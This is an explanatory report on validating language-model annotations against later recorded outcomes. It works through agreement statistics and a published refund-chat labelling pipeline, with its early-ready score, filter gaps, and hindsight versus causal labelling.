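# Checking Labels Made by Language Models Against What Happened Later

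## What does it mean to check a model's labels against outcomes?

Developers of AI systems often have a strong language model read recorded interactions, such as support chats or coding sessions, and label them with its judgements. They then use these labels to train other systems, or as the correct answers when testing them. Checking the labels against outcomes means comparing them with what happened later in the same interaction, much as a weather forecast is checked against the next day's weather.

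In an invented example, a customer writes to an online shop about boots in the wrong size. A language model later labels turn 9 of the transcript as the point when the agent could issue a refund. According to the shop's log, the agent issued it at turn 12. The example follows the layout of the 10,042 chats collected for *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Some crowd workers played customers, and others played agents who clicked buttons such as "Offer Refund" as they talked.

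The model that marked turn 9 is the *oracle model*, the language model whose labels developers use as supervision. The mark is a *model label*, a judgement attached to a turn, a step or a whole conversation. The refund at turn 12 is an *observed outcome*, something recorded after the labelled moment that the oracle model did not produce. The *outcome signal* is the measurable trace of that outcome, here a log line with the action's name and the turn number. The signal may not match the outcome. For example, if the agent sends the money through some other system, the refund happens but doesn't appear in the log.

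The three turns between the label and the refund may mean that the agent was slow, or that the label came too early. The guidelines that Chen and colleagues gave their agents require "Validate Purchase" before "Offer Refund", so if the log shows the validation at turn 11, a refund at turn 9 would have broken the rules. It's also possible that the agent could have offered the refund from turn 9 but first asked whether the customer would prefer another size. A reader can detect an early label from a log that includes the validation step, but can't use that log to tell whether the agent was slow or considerate.

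### Why developers let a model do the labelling

The most obvious reason to use models for labelling is that they cost less than people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had both people and models label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

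Using a language model saves less money when the model is expensive or the inputs are long. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of the larger GPT-5.2 Pro at about 36 cents per example, with a budget of 10,000 tokens (word pieces) each. That is not far from the 41 pence that crowd workers cost. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example. Writing and testing prompts also takes time, and Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, think that small projects may still do better by hand.

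Speed matters too. The human annotators in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) needed one to two hours per 100 examples, and people can do this work for perhaps eight hours a day. A model takes seconds to minutes per item and can run overnight.

For conversations, the level of detail probably matters most. Labelling a whole chat as "resolved" takes one judgement, but a label on every turn has to state which actions are available, which details the customer has supplied so far, and whether the action could go ahead now. A twenty-turn chat needs twenty such labels, each taking into account everything said earlier. Ding, He and colleagues (2026) train agents to propose actions before anyone asks for them, and in *ProActor* they call human labelling infeasible at the volume they need. Their ABCD+ dataset, built on the chats of Chen and colleagues, has 114,978 labelled actions. "Infeasible" may be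 a little strong, since at 8.3 cents each the labels would cost less than 10,000 dollars, although a turn deep in a long chat takes far more reading than a one-line comment.

The labels can still be wrong, even if their source is called an "oracle", which means only that the developer treats its answers as correct. The term is used in active learning, a method in which a program selects the most informative unlabelled examples and sends them to an oracle for an answer. *LAUD* (Chou and Chou, 2025) allows the oracle to be a person or a language model, and recommends a person when precision matters.

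Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn against treating the model as an "infallible oracle", because even a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a conclusion if its errors correlate with the thing under study. Suppose the oracle model marks refunds as ready too early, mostly in chats with angry customers. A developer who compares the labels with the log will conclude that agents keep angry customers waiting longer, even if the agents treat everyone alike.

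### Three things to compare a label with

The usual check is whether the model's labels agree with those of human annotators. Several people read the transcript under the same written instructions as the model and mark the turn at which a refund became possible. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) classes this check as convergent validity, which means agreement with another, trusted measurement of the same thing.

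When a human annotator disagrees with the model, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the instructions may allow more than one reading. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) describe these possibilities in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, and therefore reject the presumption that the human label is correct. "Could issue a refund" probably allows more than one reading, since it might mean that shop policy permits the refund or that the agent has every detail needed to send it.

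Agreement with human annotators can also mislead, because they read the same transcript as the model. If the warehouse had already refunded the order, the transcript might not show it, and both labels could be wrong. And if the annotators see the model's answer before giving their own, some of the agreement may be deference.

Agreement with other models is cheap enough to run on every turn. Its weakness is that models can be wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, study LLM judges, language models asked to score or compare outputs, and point out that these can share training data, training procedures and blind spots. They express the loss as an effective number of judges:

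$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with unrelated errors count as ten. At a correlation of 0.2 they count as about 3.6, and at 1 they are a single judge asked ten times. (The figure describes how much independent information the votes carry. It does not predict how often the majority is right.)

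Asking the same model again is even weaker, because it tests only whether the model repeats itself. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) states that "consistency is not validity". If all ten models take "I'd like my money back" as enough for a refund, their agreement is evidence of little beyond how models interpret that sentence.

Agreement with later events, the subject of this report, is a form of what Desai and colleagues call predictive validity. It is appealing because the refund in the log didn't come from someone reading turn 9 and judging it, so the log entry isn't just another opinion about the transcript.

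But the later event is also an imperfect standard. If an action would have been right but nobody took it, it doesn't appear in the record. Ding and colleagues note this about their own data, where more actions were suitable than occurred. Events also happen for bad reasons. An agent may grant a refund that policy forbids, just to end a quarrel, and a match with the label then shows that the model predicted what the agent would do, not that the refund was in order. Finally, the oracle model may have already read turn 12 when it labelled turn 9. Comparing labels with an outcome that the labelling model had seen is a *circular check*, and it doesn't test the labels independently.

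### Scoring the match

Now take 100 turns, each from a different conversation. For every turn the oracle model states whether the agent could issue a refund, and the log shows whether the agent issued one within the next three turns. The window is a choice. With three turns, the label at turn 9 counts as a match for the refund at turn 12; with two, it would count as an error. Suppose the invented counts come out like this:

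| | Refund within three turns | No refund within three turns | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model label "ready" | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Model label "not ready" | 3 | 89 | 92 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of turns on which the label and the log agree, here 2 + 89 out of 100, or 91%. The *base rate* is how often the event happens, here 5%. *Precision* is the share of "ready" labels followed by a refund, 2 of 8, or 25%. *Recall* is the share of refunds that came after a "ready" label, 2 of 5, or 40%.

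Precision means little without the base rate. A labeller that marked turns at random would have a precision of about 5%, so 25% is five times what guessing would achieve, even though no refund followed three of every four "ready" labels.

Accuracy does not show any of this, since a labeller that never marked a turn would score 95% and beat the oracle model. Fang and colleagues would therefore use accuracy only for data in which the classes are of similar size.

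*Cohen's kappa* is the standard correction. It asks how far the agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.91. The chance agreement $P_e$ is the product of the two rates of "yes" (0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004) plus the product of the two rates of "no" (0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874), which is 0.878. Kappa is then 0.032 / 0.122, or about 0.26. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) follows the convention that values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate discord.

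Accuracy is therefore 91%, but kappa is at a level most readers would call poor, because refunds are rare. If refunds had followed half of the turns, and the model had marked half of them as ready, the same 91% accuracy would have given a kappa of 0.82. Without the two hits, but with the same totals, accuracy would fall only to 87%, while kappa would drop below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) explains that when nearly every case is a "no", chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements over the rare cases are enough to make kappa low.

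Zec and colleagues attribute this to a fault in kappa rather than in the labels. They recommend replacing kappa with AC1, a statistic that calculates chance agreement differently. For this table, chance agreement is 0.12 under AC1 instead of 0.88, and AC1 is 0.90. But the labeller that never marks anything gets 0.95 on AC1 and 0 on kappa, so when the labels are meant to find a rare event, AC1 seems to have the same problem as accuracy. Fang and colleagues advise reporting kappa together with precision and recall for each class, which seems safer here.

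No formula makes up for having only five refunds, though. If one more of them had come a turn sooner, it would have fallen inside the window after a "ready" label, and precision would have risen from 25% to 38%.

Some labels are amounts or grades, and for those the common measure is *rank correlation*. It compares only the order of two lists: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. Say the oracle model estimates that five tasks will take 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours, and the workers log 4, 3, 9, 15 and 24. Only the two shortest tasks have swapped places. In Spearman's version, with $d$ the difference between a task's two ranks and $n$ the number of tasks,

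$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

That correlation is close to perfect, but the estimates are off by 7.2 hours on average. Labels like these would be good enough for deciding which task to start first, but too inaccurate for budgeting. A report should give the average error in hours alongside the correlation whenever the size of the numbers matters.

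### Which later events can serve

The refund is a convenient outcome because it is a discrete act with a time attached. Other interactions leave other traces.

| Outcome signal | Example | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | Agent clicks "Offer Refund" | Seconds to a few turns | Shows what the worker did, not what else would have been right |
| Next message | Customer writes "that's not what I asked" | One turn | Hard to interpret, and silence can mean anything |
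| Explicit rating | Stars or a thumbs-up | End of the conversation | Few people rate, and their mood and expectations colour the score |
| Logged quantity | Hours booked to a task | Hours to weeks | People round, forget, or book to the wrong task |
| Programmatic test | New code passes its test suite | Seconds to minutes | Covers only what the author of the test thought of |
| Purchase or return visit | Customer orders again | Days to months | Price, season and habit affect it too |

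Recorded actions are the easiest to match with labels. *TRACER* (2026) describes the chats of Chen and colleagues as recording actions separately from the conversation, with each action already placed in the sequence of turns. The user's next message arrives almost as fast, but someone has to interpret it. Researchers call this kind of evidence *implicit feedback*, meaning signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users do or write without giving a rating.

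A longer delay generally gives other causes more time to act. A customer who got a refund in January may come back in March because of the refund or because of a sale. One remedy is to compare groups. Chou and Chou trained a product classifier on oracle labels, put it into a system that targets advertisements, and compared its click rate with that of the old keyword-based classifier. If the two versions run side by side, price and season affect both alike. However, the clicks then measure the classifier as a whole, so a wrong label on any one product can go unnoticed.

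## How are a model's labels made and matched to recorded actions?

A log of actions lets researchers check labels one by one, and Ding and colleagues describe their method in enough detail to trace a label from the prompt to the click used to check it. They used the shop chats of Chen and colleagues, in which agents had 30 possible actions. A chat in the training data has about 22 turns but fewer than four clicks on average, so the agent clicked nothing on most of the turns that the oracle model labels.

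To propose actions early, an agent must learn the turn at which each action becomes possible. The log records only the turn on which a human took the action, so the oracle model supplies the earlier turn, and the log serves as a partial check on that label.

### Building the catalogue

Before labelling starts, the pipeline needs a catalogue of the actions the model may propose. A template program builds it from three files. The first describes how the actions relate to each other and combine into workflows. The second describes each action and the details it takes, such as an order number or an amount, and the third lists which details are required. The result is a single list of function definitions, similar to those that let a language model operate other software.

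An action should count as ready only once all its required details are present, so the list of required details affects the timing of every label. Ding and colleagues derive the list from samples of each action. A detail that appears in every sample becomes required, and any other becomes optional. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the list depends on the samples. If every sampled refund happens to include the customer's reason, the reason becomes required, and the model should not label a refund "ready" until the customer has given one, even if the shop would have paid without it. If a single sample lacks an order number, the order number becomes optional, and refunds look ready too early.

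### Asking about one turn at a time

Each request to the oracle model covers one turn and contains the whole chat, that turn, the catalogue and a blank form. Ding and colleagues deliberately include the turns that came later, and they also compare this labeller with one that reads only the past. They instruct the model to list only actions relevant to the current turn, to return an empty list if there are none, and to be conservative with the ready status: "only use when conditions are clearly met".

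The instruction that the model should "consider the full dialogue context" when it judges which details are available looks risky. A model that takes this literally could treat a detail from turn 15 as available at turn 9. Presumably the instruction means that an order number from turn 3 still counts at turn 9.

The published configuration specifies GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, with a temperature of 0.1, which keeps random variation between answers low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists the model at $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. Labelling 10,042 chats of about 22 turns each takes about 220,000 requests. If each request used 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens (a guess), labelling the whole dataset would cost about $370.

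GPT-4.1 mini was cheap, but its ability was limited. OpenAI reported that the model scored 35.8% on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model correctly uses information from earlier in a conversation. A labeller needs this skill to keep track of which details the customer has supplied. Much stronger models exist now, and OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT but keep it available to developers for now. The percentages below describe only this small model from 2025. A newer model would probably produce better labels, and switching to one only requires changing the pipeline's configuration file.

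The choice of labeling model also affects how other models are scored. Ding and colleagues score newer models, including GPT-5.1, partly by how well their proposals agree with the labels. Where GPT-5.1 disagrees with a label, the label counts as right, even though a weaker model made it.

### What a label contains

The model fills in the same fields for every action it considers relevant. The table shows how the refund label might look at two turns of the invented chat about the boots.

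| Field | Possible values | Turn 5 | Turn 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A name from the catalogue | Offer Refund | Offer Refund |
| Required details | Supplied or not, with the value | Order number missing | Order number supplied |
| Optional details | Supplied or not, with the value | Reason: wrong size | Reason: wrong size |
| Readiness | Low, medium, high | Low | High |
| Confidence | Low, medium, high | Medium | High |
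| Status | Pending, ready to trigger, triggered, repeatable, dismissed | Pending | Ready to trigger |

"Pending" means the action is relevant but something is missing. "Triggered" means the agent has carried it out, and "dismissed" means the chance has passed, for example because the customer declined. The form has no field for whether shop policy allows the action. The catalogue may contain the rule that "Validate Purchase" comes before "Offer Refund", but the model has nowhere to record that it applied the rule, so someone inspecting the label can't tell whether the model considered it.

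Ding and colleagues use the term *reference action* for an action that the oracle model marks as suitable at a given turn. They avoid the term "ground truth" because an earlier or later turn might be equally valid, and for the same reason they record a range of turns for each action. This *ready range* contains every turn at which the model marks the action as "ready to trigger" or "triggered". If the model marks the refund as ready to trigger at turns 9, 10 and 11 and as triggered at turn 12, the ready range is {9, 10, 11, 12}.

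The range depends only on the status, so a "ready" with low confidence counts as much as one with high confidence. The model labels each turn in a separate request, so the range can have gaps. For example, the model could mark the refund as ready at turn 3, pending at turn 4, and ready again at turn 9.

### Scoring a label against a click

To compare the range with the log, Ding and colleagues take each click and find the ready range of the action with the same name. Let $t$ be the turn of the click, $s$ the earliest turn in the range, and $\sigma$ a margin that the developer chooses. The *early-ready score* of the click is

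$$EC = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s + \sigma \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a margin of 0, the label passes if the action was ready by the turn on which the agent took it. With a margin of 3, the action must have been ready at least three turns earlier. A chat's score is the average over its clicks.

Suppose the agent in the boots chat clicked three buttons:

| Action | First ready | Click | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
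|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pull Up Account | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Validate Purchase | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer Refund | 9 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of the chat | | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues keep a chat only if it scores above 0.8 at a margin of 0, so this one doesn't qualify. It falls short because the agent validated the purchase two turns earlier than the model had labelled as possible. The label may well be wrong. But perhaps the agent acted too soon, or read the order number off a screen that isn't part of the transcript, and in either case the label was reasonable given the text. The score counts all three cases as labelling errors.

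A chat's score must be above 0.8, so a single failed click usually keeps it from passing. One failure lowers the score to 0.67 with three scored clicks, to 0.75 with four, and to exactly 0.8 with five. A chat therefore needs at least six scored clicks to pass with one failure, and the average chat has fewer than four.

The filter also works on whole chats, so a chat that passes keeps all of its labels, even those that can't be checked against the log because the agent never took the action.

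### Results on 10,042 chats

| Margin σ | Clicks that pass | Share | Chats scoring above 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25,715 | 87.14% | 70.27% |
| 1 | 12,602 | 42.71% | 21.10% |
| 2 | 7,424 | 25.16% | 11.42% |
| 3 | 4,982 | 16.88% | 6.62% |
| 4 | 3,477 | 11.78% | 4.07% |

At a margin of 0 the filter leaves the 7,042 chats of ABCD+: 5,647 for training, 703 for validation and 692 for testing. (Elsewhere in the paper the number of chats above the line is 7,058, a difference too small to matter.)

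The drop between the first two rows matters more than the 87%. If a click passes at a margin of 0 but fails at 1, its label begins on the same turn as the click. Subtracting the second row from the first gives 13,113 such clicks, or about 44%. So for about half of the labels that pass, the model found the action possible only on the turn when the agent took it.

There are two possible explanations. In many chats, the last missing detail probably arrives just before the click, as when the customer types the order number and the agent uses it at once. The label is then correct, and the agent could not have acted earlier. Alternatively, the model may have noticed the agent carrying out the action and marked it as "triggered". Because "triggered" counts as ready, the label passes even though the model predicted nothing. The totals don't distinguish these cases, but counting how many of the 13,113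 labels begin with "triggered" and how many with "ready to trigger" would largely do so.

Either way, these labels are of little use for training an agent to act early. The agent could learn to act before the human did only from the 43% that pass at a margin of 1.

### A labeller that marks everything as ready

The early-ready score limits how late a label may begin but not how early. At a margin of 0, a labeller that ignored the conversation and marked all 30 actions as ready from turn 1 would pass on every click, because 1 is never greater than $t$. It would score 100%, while the oracle model scores 87%. A larger margin makes the comparison worse. At a margin of 4, this labeller would fail only on clicks in the first four turns, while the oracle model passes on just 12% of clicks.

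So a high score is evidence that the model didn't mark actions too late, but it doesn't show whether the model marked them too early. For an agent that acts on its own, marking an action too early is probably more dangerous, since a refund at turn 1 goes out before anyone has checked the order.

Even one accidental "ready" can cause a milder version of the problem created by marking every action, because the score uses only the earliest turn in the range. Suppose the model has an independent 3% chance of wrongly marking the refund as ready on each turn before a refund is possible. Over ten such turns, the chance of at least one wrong mark is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. In those chats, the label passes no matter how late the model's other marks are.

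The published figures suggest that some labels may begin very early. Ding and colleagues report an average distance of 2.41 turns between the earliest ready turn and the click, even though half of the passing labels have a distance of zero and another fifth have a distance of one. If the average covers only passing labels, the 3,477 that begin four or more turns early must begin about 14 turns early on average, in chats of about 22 turns. If it also covers late labels, counted by their distance in either direction, the very early and late labels together average about 8 turns from the click. Some early labels may be right, since an account look-up, for example, can be possible as soon as the customer gives a name.

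Matching by name can also credit the model with a prediction it never made. If an agent looks up an account at turn 4, mistypes, and looks it up again at turn 15, the score compares both clicks with the same earliest ready turn, so the repeat passes with a lead of eleven turns. The score also doesn't include details such as order numbers, so a label for "Validate Purchase" with the wrong order number still passes.

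The simplest fix would be to limit how early a label can begin. If it had to begin no more than three turns before the click, 22,238 clicks would pass, or 75% instead of 87%. But this would also reject labels that are early and correct, the kind Ding and colleagues most want. Counting labels for actions that never happened would detect the lazy labeller, because with 30 actions per chat, at least 88% of its ready ranges would have no matching click, compared with 47% for the oracle model. This count wouldn't detect a labeller that used the rest of the transcript to identify the actions the agent eventually took and marked only those as ready from turn 1.

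The check lacks an independent record of the earliest turn at which an action was possible. Ding and colleagues describe a protocol for collecting one from human annotators. The annotators would read a chat turn by turn and note the first turn at which every required detail was present and confirmed. If the budget allowed, they would also note how long the action remained appropriate. Two people would independently label at least a tenth of the chats, to measure how often they chose the same turn or came within a few turns of each other. With this record, a label that begins at turn 1 for an action that became possible at turn 9 would count as an error because it is eight turns too early. However, the protocol lets annotators start from actions the pipeline has suggested, which could make them less likely to notice an action the model missed.

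### Which clicks the 87% covers

Ding and colleagues report that 80.89% of the agents' actions have a label and that 87.14% have a label ready in time. These percentages can't be shares of the same total, because the actions with a label ready in time are a subset of the actions with a label.

The published counts suggest that the five percentages in the results are shares of labelled clicks only. If 25,715 passing clicks are 87.14% of a total, that total is about 29,500, and 29,509 is the only whole number that gives all five percentages after rounding. The paper separately counts 6,973 clicks with no label, which would bring the total to 36,482. Of those, 29,509 is 80.89%, exactly the reported share. The labeller that reads only the past left 11,397 clicks without a label, which is 31.24% of 36,482, and the paper's figures for that labeller imply the same share. A total of 36,482 clicks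 in 10,042 chats is also 3.6 per chat, which agrees with the average that Ding and colleagues give.

The 87.14% therefore very probably covers only clicks whose action the model had labelled somewhere in the chat. The paper does not state this, and it is inferred here from rounded figures, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Over all 36,482 clicks, the pass rate is 70.5%.

| Label begins | Clicks | Share of labelled clicks | Share of all clicks |
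|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four or more turns before the click | 3,477 | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Three turns before | 1,505 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Two turns before | 2,442 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| One turn before | 5,178 | 17.5% | 14.2% |
| On the same turn | 13,113 | 44.4% | 35.9% |
| After the click, or never ready | 3,794 | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| No label | 6,973 | – | 19.1% |

By this count, the share of labels that begin on the turn of the click falls from 44% to 36%, and the model labels 35% of all clicks before the agent makes them. Its most common error is missing an action entirely, which happens almost twice as often as labeling one late.

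The same gap seems to affect the filter. The average chat score at a margin of 0 is 0.89. If clicks without a label counted as failures, the average should be near 0.70, so these clicks are apparently left out of the chat scores as well. A chat with four clicks, of which the model labelled one in time and missed three, would then score a perfect 1 and enter the training data. An agent trained on that chat would learn that no action was needed at three points where a human acted.

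If the filter counted missing labels as failures, about 28% of chats would pass, according to a rough estimate that treats every click as an independent chance of failure. This uses all 3.6 clicks in the average chat and a pass rate of 0.70. For labelled clicks alone, of which the average chat has 2.9, the same method gives $0.87^{2.9}$, or about 67% of chats without a failure, which is close to the actual 70% above the cutoff.

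The true share is probably higher than that, because the missing labels aren't spread evenly. The model missed only 1.3% of account look-ups, the most frequent action, so the missing labels must be concentrated in other kinds of action, and perhaps in the chats that involve them. Still, a filter of this kind might keep well under half of the data instead of 70%. Keeping the chats and excluding only the turns with an unlabelled click from training would discard less data, and anyone with the log can find those turns.

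Ding and colleagues' other dataset, 968 transcripts of phone calls between mortgage officers and their clients, has no log of actions, so these checks, the early-ready score and the filter, are not available for it. To compensate, the researchers told the oracle model to mark an action as ready only on clear evidence, with every required detail present, and to consider what the client wants as well as what the client has supplied. These stricter instructions may have helped. But the calls average 47 turns, more than twice as many as the shop chats, and involve a different set of 13 actions, so the pass rate from the shop chats is a poor guide to how many of the 30,610 mortgage labels are right.

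## Should the labelling model see what happened next?

When Ding and colleagues ask the oracle model about turn 9 of a chat, they send it the whole chat, including the turns after turn 9. This is *hindsight labelling*. In *causal labelling*, the model gets only the turn being labelled and the earlier ones, so it has no more information than a live agent would have had at that point.

The argument for showing the labelling model later turns is that people rarely explain everything at once. A customer may write "these are no good" at turn 5 and mention only at turn 8 that the boots are a size too small. Given turn 8, the model can label a refund or an exchange as already worth preparing at turn 5. Ding and colleagues argue that later turns help the model find actions that would have been useful at each moment, and that an agent given only the conversation so far can learn to approximate these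 labels.

They compare this to a technique from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues trained a robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, and rewarded it only for completing the task. An untrained arm almost always fails, so it gets almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the arm should push a puck to point A, but the puck stops at point B. The method also treats the attempt as if the goal had been B, which makes it a success. The arm learns how to reach B, and after enough attempts it can reach A as well. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the effect as an implicit curriculum, in which easy goals come first and goals closer to the intended ones come later.

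The analogy is fairly loose. In the robot's case, a fixed rule recalculates the reward from the puck's position, so the relabelled attempt is successful "by construction", as *GCHR* (2025) puts it. A language model that reads turn 12 and then labels a refund as possible at turn 9 can be wrong. The robot also receives the new goal, B, as part of its input, whereas the agent that Ding and colleagues train sees only the first nine turns, even though turn 12 influenced its label.

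### The same chats with and without the future

To find out whether the labeller needs the later turns, Ding and colleagues labelled all 10,042 shop chats again without them.

| Measure | Hindsight | Causal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicks whose action has a label | 80.89% | 68.76% |
| Clicks with a label ready in time | 87.14% | 78.61% |
| Mean distance from first ready turn to click | 2.41 turns | 3.75 turns |
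| Unmatched labels (the action never occurred) | 47.18% | 58.10% |
| Account look-ups with no label | 1.3% | 45.5% |
| Standard deviation of chat scores | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Chats scoring above 0.8 | 7,058 | 5,746 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that information from future turns is critical for reliable labels. For timeliness, the advantage of hindsight is probably even larger than the table shows, because the table counts only labelled clicks. As shares of all clicks, the figures are about 70% with hindsight and 54% without.

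The causal labeller proposed more actions than the hindsight labeller, but fewer of them were actions that the agent went on to take. Adding the published counts of matched and unmatched ranges gives 57,200 proposed actions for the causal labeller and 53,566 for the hindsight labeller.

The distance in turns is harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues count a smaller distance as more precise, which is odd for labels meant to teach an agent to act early. A labeller that copied every click onto the turn where it happened would have a distance of zero, so it would look better than one that correctly recognised a refund as possible four turns ahead. Some of the long distances are probably mistakes, but the average doesn't show how many.

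### Better judgement or copying?

If the labeller has already read the recorded click, its agreement with that click is partly copying, so the comparison is circular. Either copying or better judgement would produce a table like the one above.

A rough calculation shows how little copying it would take. The causal labeller has a label for 68.76% of clicks. Suppose the hindsight labeller is no better at judging, but finds the answer in the later turns for a share $c$ of the clicks it would otherwise have missed:

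$$0.6876 + c\,(1 - 0.6876) = 0.8089, \qquad c \approx 0.39.$$

The whole gain in coverage could therefore come from copying about two in five of the missed clicks, from better judgement with no copying, or from a mixture of the two.

How easily the labeller could copy depends on whether its input included the action lines, the log entries that record each click. Ding and colleagues' prompt has a slot for the full dialogue, but they don't specify which lines go into it. They write that labelling "operates purely from conversation context" and does not require recorded actions, which suggests that they left the action lines out, although a labeller may receive information it does not require. Their form also includes the status "triggered", which a labeller can use only if something in the chat shows that the agent acted.

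The results are mixed on whether the labeller copied clicks. It missed 19% of them, so any copying was partial. But judgement alone doesn't easily explain the account look-ups, because a look-up needs little more than the customer's name, and both labellers read the turn where the customer gives it. GPT-4.1-mini may have proposed a look-up only once later turns showed what the customer wanted, or those turns may have revealed that the agent had made one. If the action lines had been in the chat, though, the causal labeller would also have read each look-up once it happened, and could have marked it as "triggered". It missed almost half of them, which is some evidence that the lines were absent.

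Even without action lines, agents talk about what they are doing. An agent who says "I've just refunded your card" at turn 13 reveals the click about as clearly as the log does. So the experiment can't separate better judgement from leakage, whether or not the input included action lines.

### Keeping the answer from the labeller

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the outcome. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested such an instruction on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang revealed an outcome and asked the model what it would have forecast from the situation alone.

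People who know an outcome tend to judge it more probable than they would have beforehand, which *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) describes as hindsight bias. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave estimates that were slightly too low. Leaving out that instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 percentage points for Sonnet and 0.9 for the higher Flash setting, both below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

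So current models may have little human-like hindsight bias, at least about everyday events. Long transcripts could be different, and Jhang cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing the outcome shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines. Even a labeller without this bias could copy from later turns. If a developer asks which actions suit turn 9 and supplies turn 12 as context, the labeller can reasonably use turn 12.

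A stricter design hides the action lines and keeps the later speech. Evidence from medicine suggests that this removes less hindsight than one would hope. Benchmarks for diagnostic AI often present cases written up after the diagnosis was known. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models three descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They then repeated the test with all diagnosis terms deleted.

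| Description of the patient | Correct, full text | Correct, diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reconstruction from the triage record and earlier history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the terms lowered every score but left the gaps between the descriptions almost unchanged. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut), still pointed to the answer. The hospital database lacks the notes doctors made at the bedside, so some of the extra detail may have been available when the patient arrived. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

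In a shop chat, a sentence like "you should see the money in three to five days" plays the same role as "melena", and it remains after the "Offer Refund" line is deleted. Zhu and colleagues found that placeholders can also become a cue. An entry reading "action hidden" at turn 12, or a jump in the numbering from 11 to 13, shows when the agent clicked. It's safer to delete the line and renumber the turns.

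A developer can also hold out one outcome signal. The labeller reads the later conversation, including clicks, but the developer scores its labels on something else, such as whether the customer reopened the case within a week. This works only if the rest of the record doesn't reveal the held-out signal, and a customer who signs off with "thanks, all sorted" has partly revealed it. The developer can check by training a simple classifier to predict the signal from the text that the labeller will read. If the classifier does well, the signal isn't really hidden. Zhu and colleagues found this problem with a similar test. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the diagnosis from the discharge history in 55.9% of cases, while a classifier given the real examination results did so in only 40.0%.

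The cleanest design is to show the labelling model only the conversation up to the point being labelled, then score its labels against what happened next, because the model can't copy from text it wasn't given. However, the shop chats have been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on them. Using chats recorded after the model's training data ends would avoid this.

Causal labels are somewhat worse, at least with GPT-4.1-mini, which had a label ready in time for 54% of clicks, compared with 70% for hindsight labels. But 54% is a fairer estimate of what the model can infer from the past, because the 70% includes an unknown amount of copying from later events. A developer who prefers hindsight labels for training can still run the causal labeller on a sample, so that at least one reported figure is free of leakage.

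### Changing the ending

Changing the ending of a chat measures how much a given labeller copies from it, which none of these designs does. For example, a tester can keep the first nine turns of the chat about the boots and write three continuations. In one the agent issues a refund at turn 12, in another the customer takes a larger size, and in the last the customer gives up and leaves. Whether a refund could go ahead at turn 9 depends only on what had happened by then, so the label should be the same in all three versions.

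Researchers have used this design on people. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors the same clinical case with one of three endings: suicide, homicide or no adverse incident. Similar experiments have been done on language models. Yao et al. (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, varied the recorded outcomes of past cases independently of their facts to find out which influences a model's decision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which LLM judges saw randomised earlier scores. These scores carried no information about the answer being judged, so following them could only be an error.

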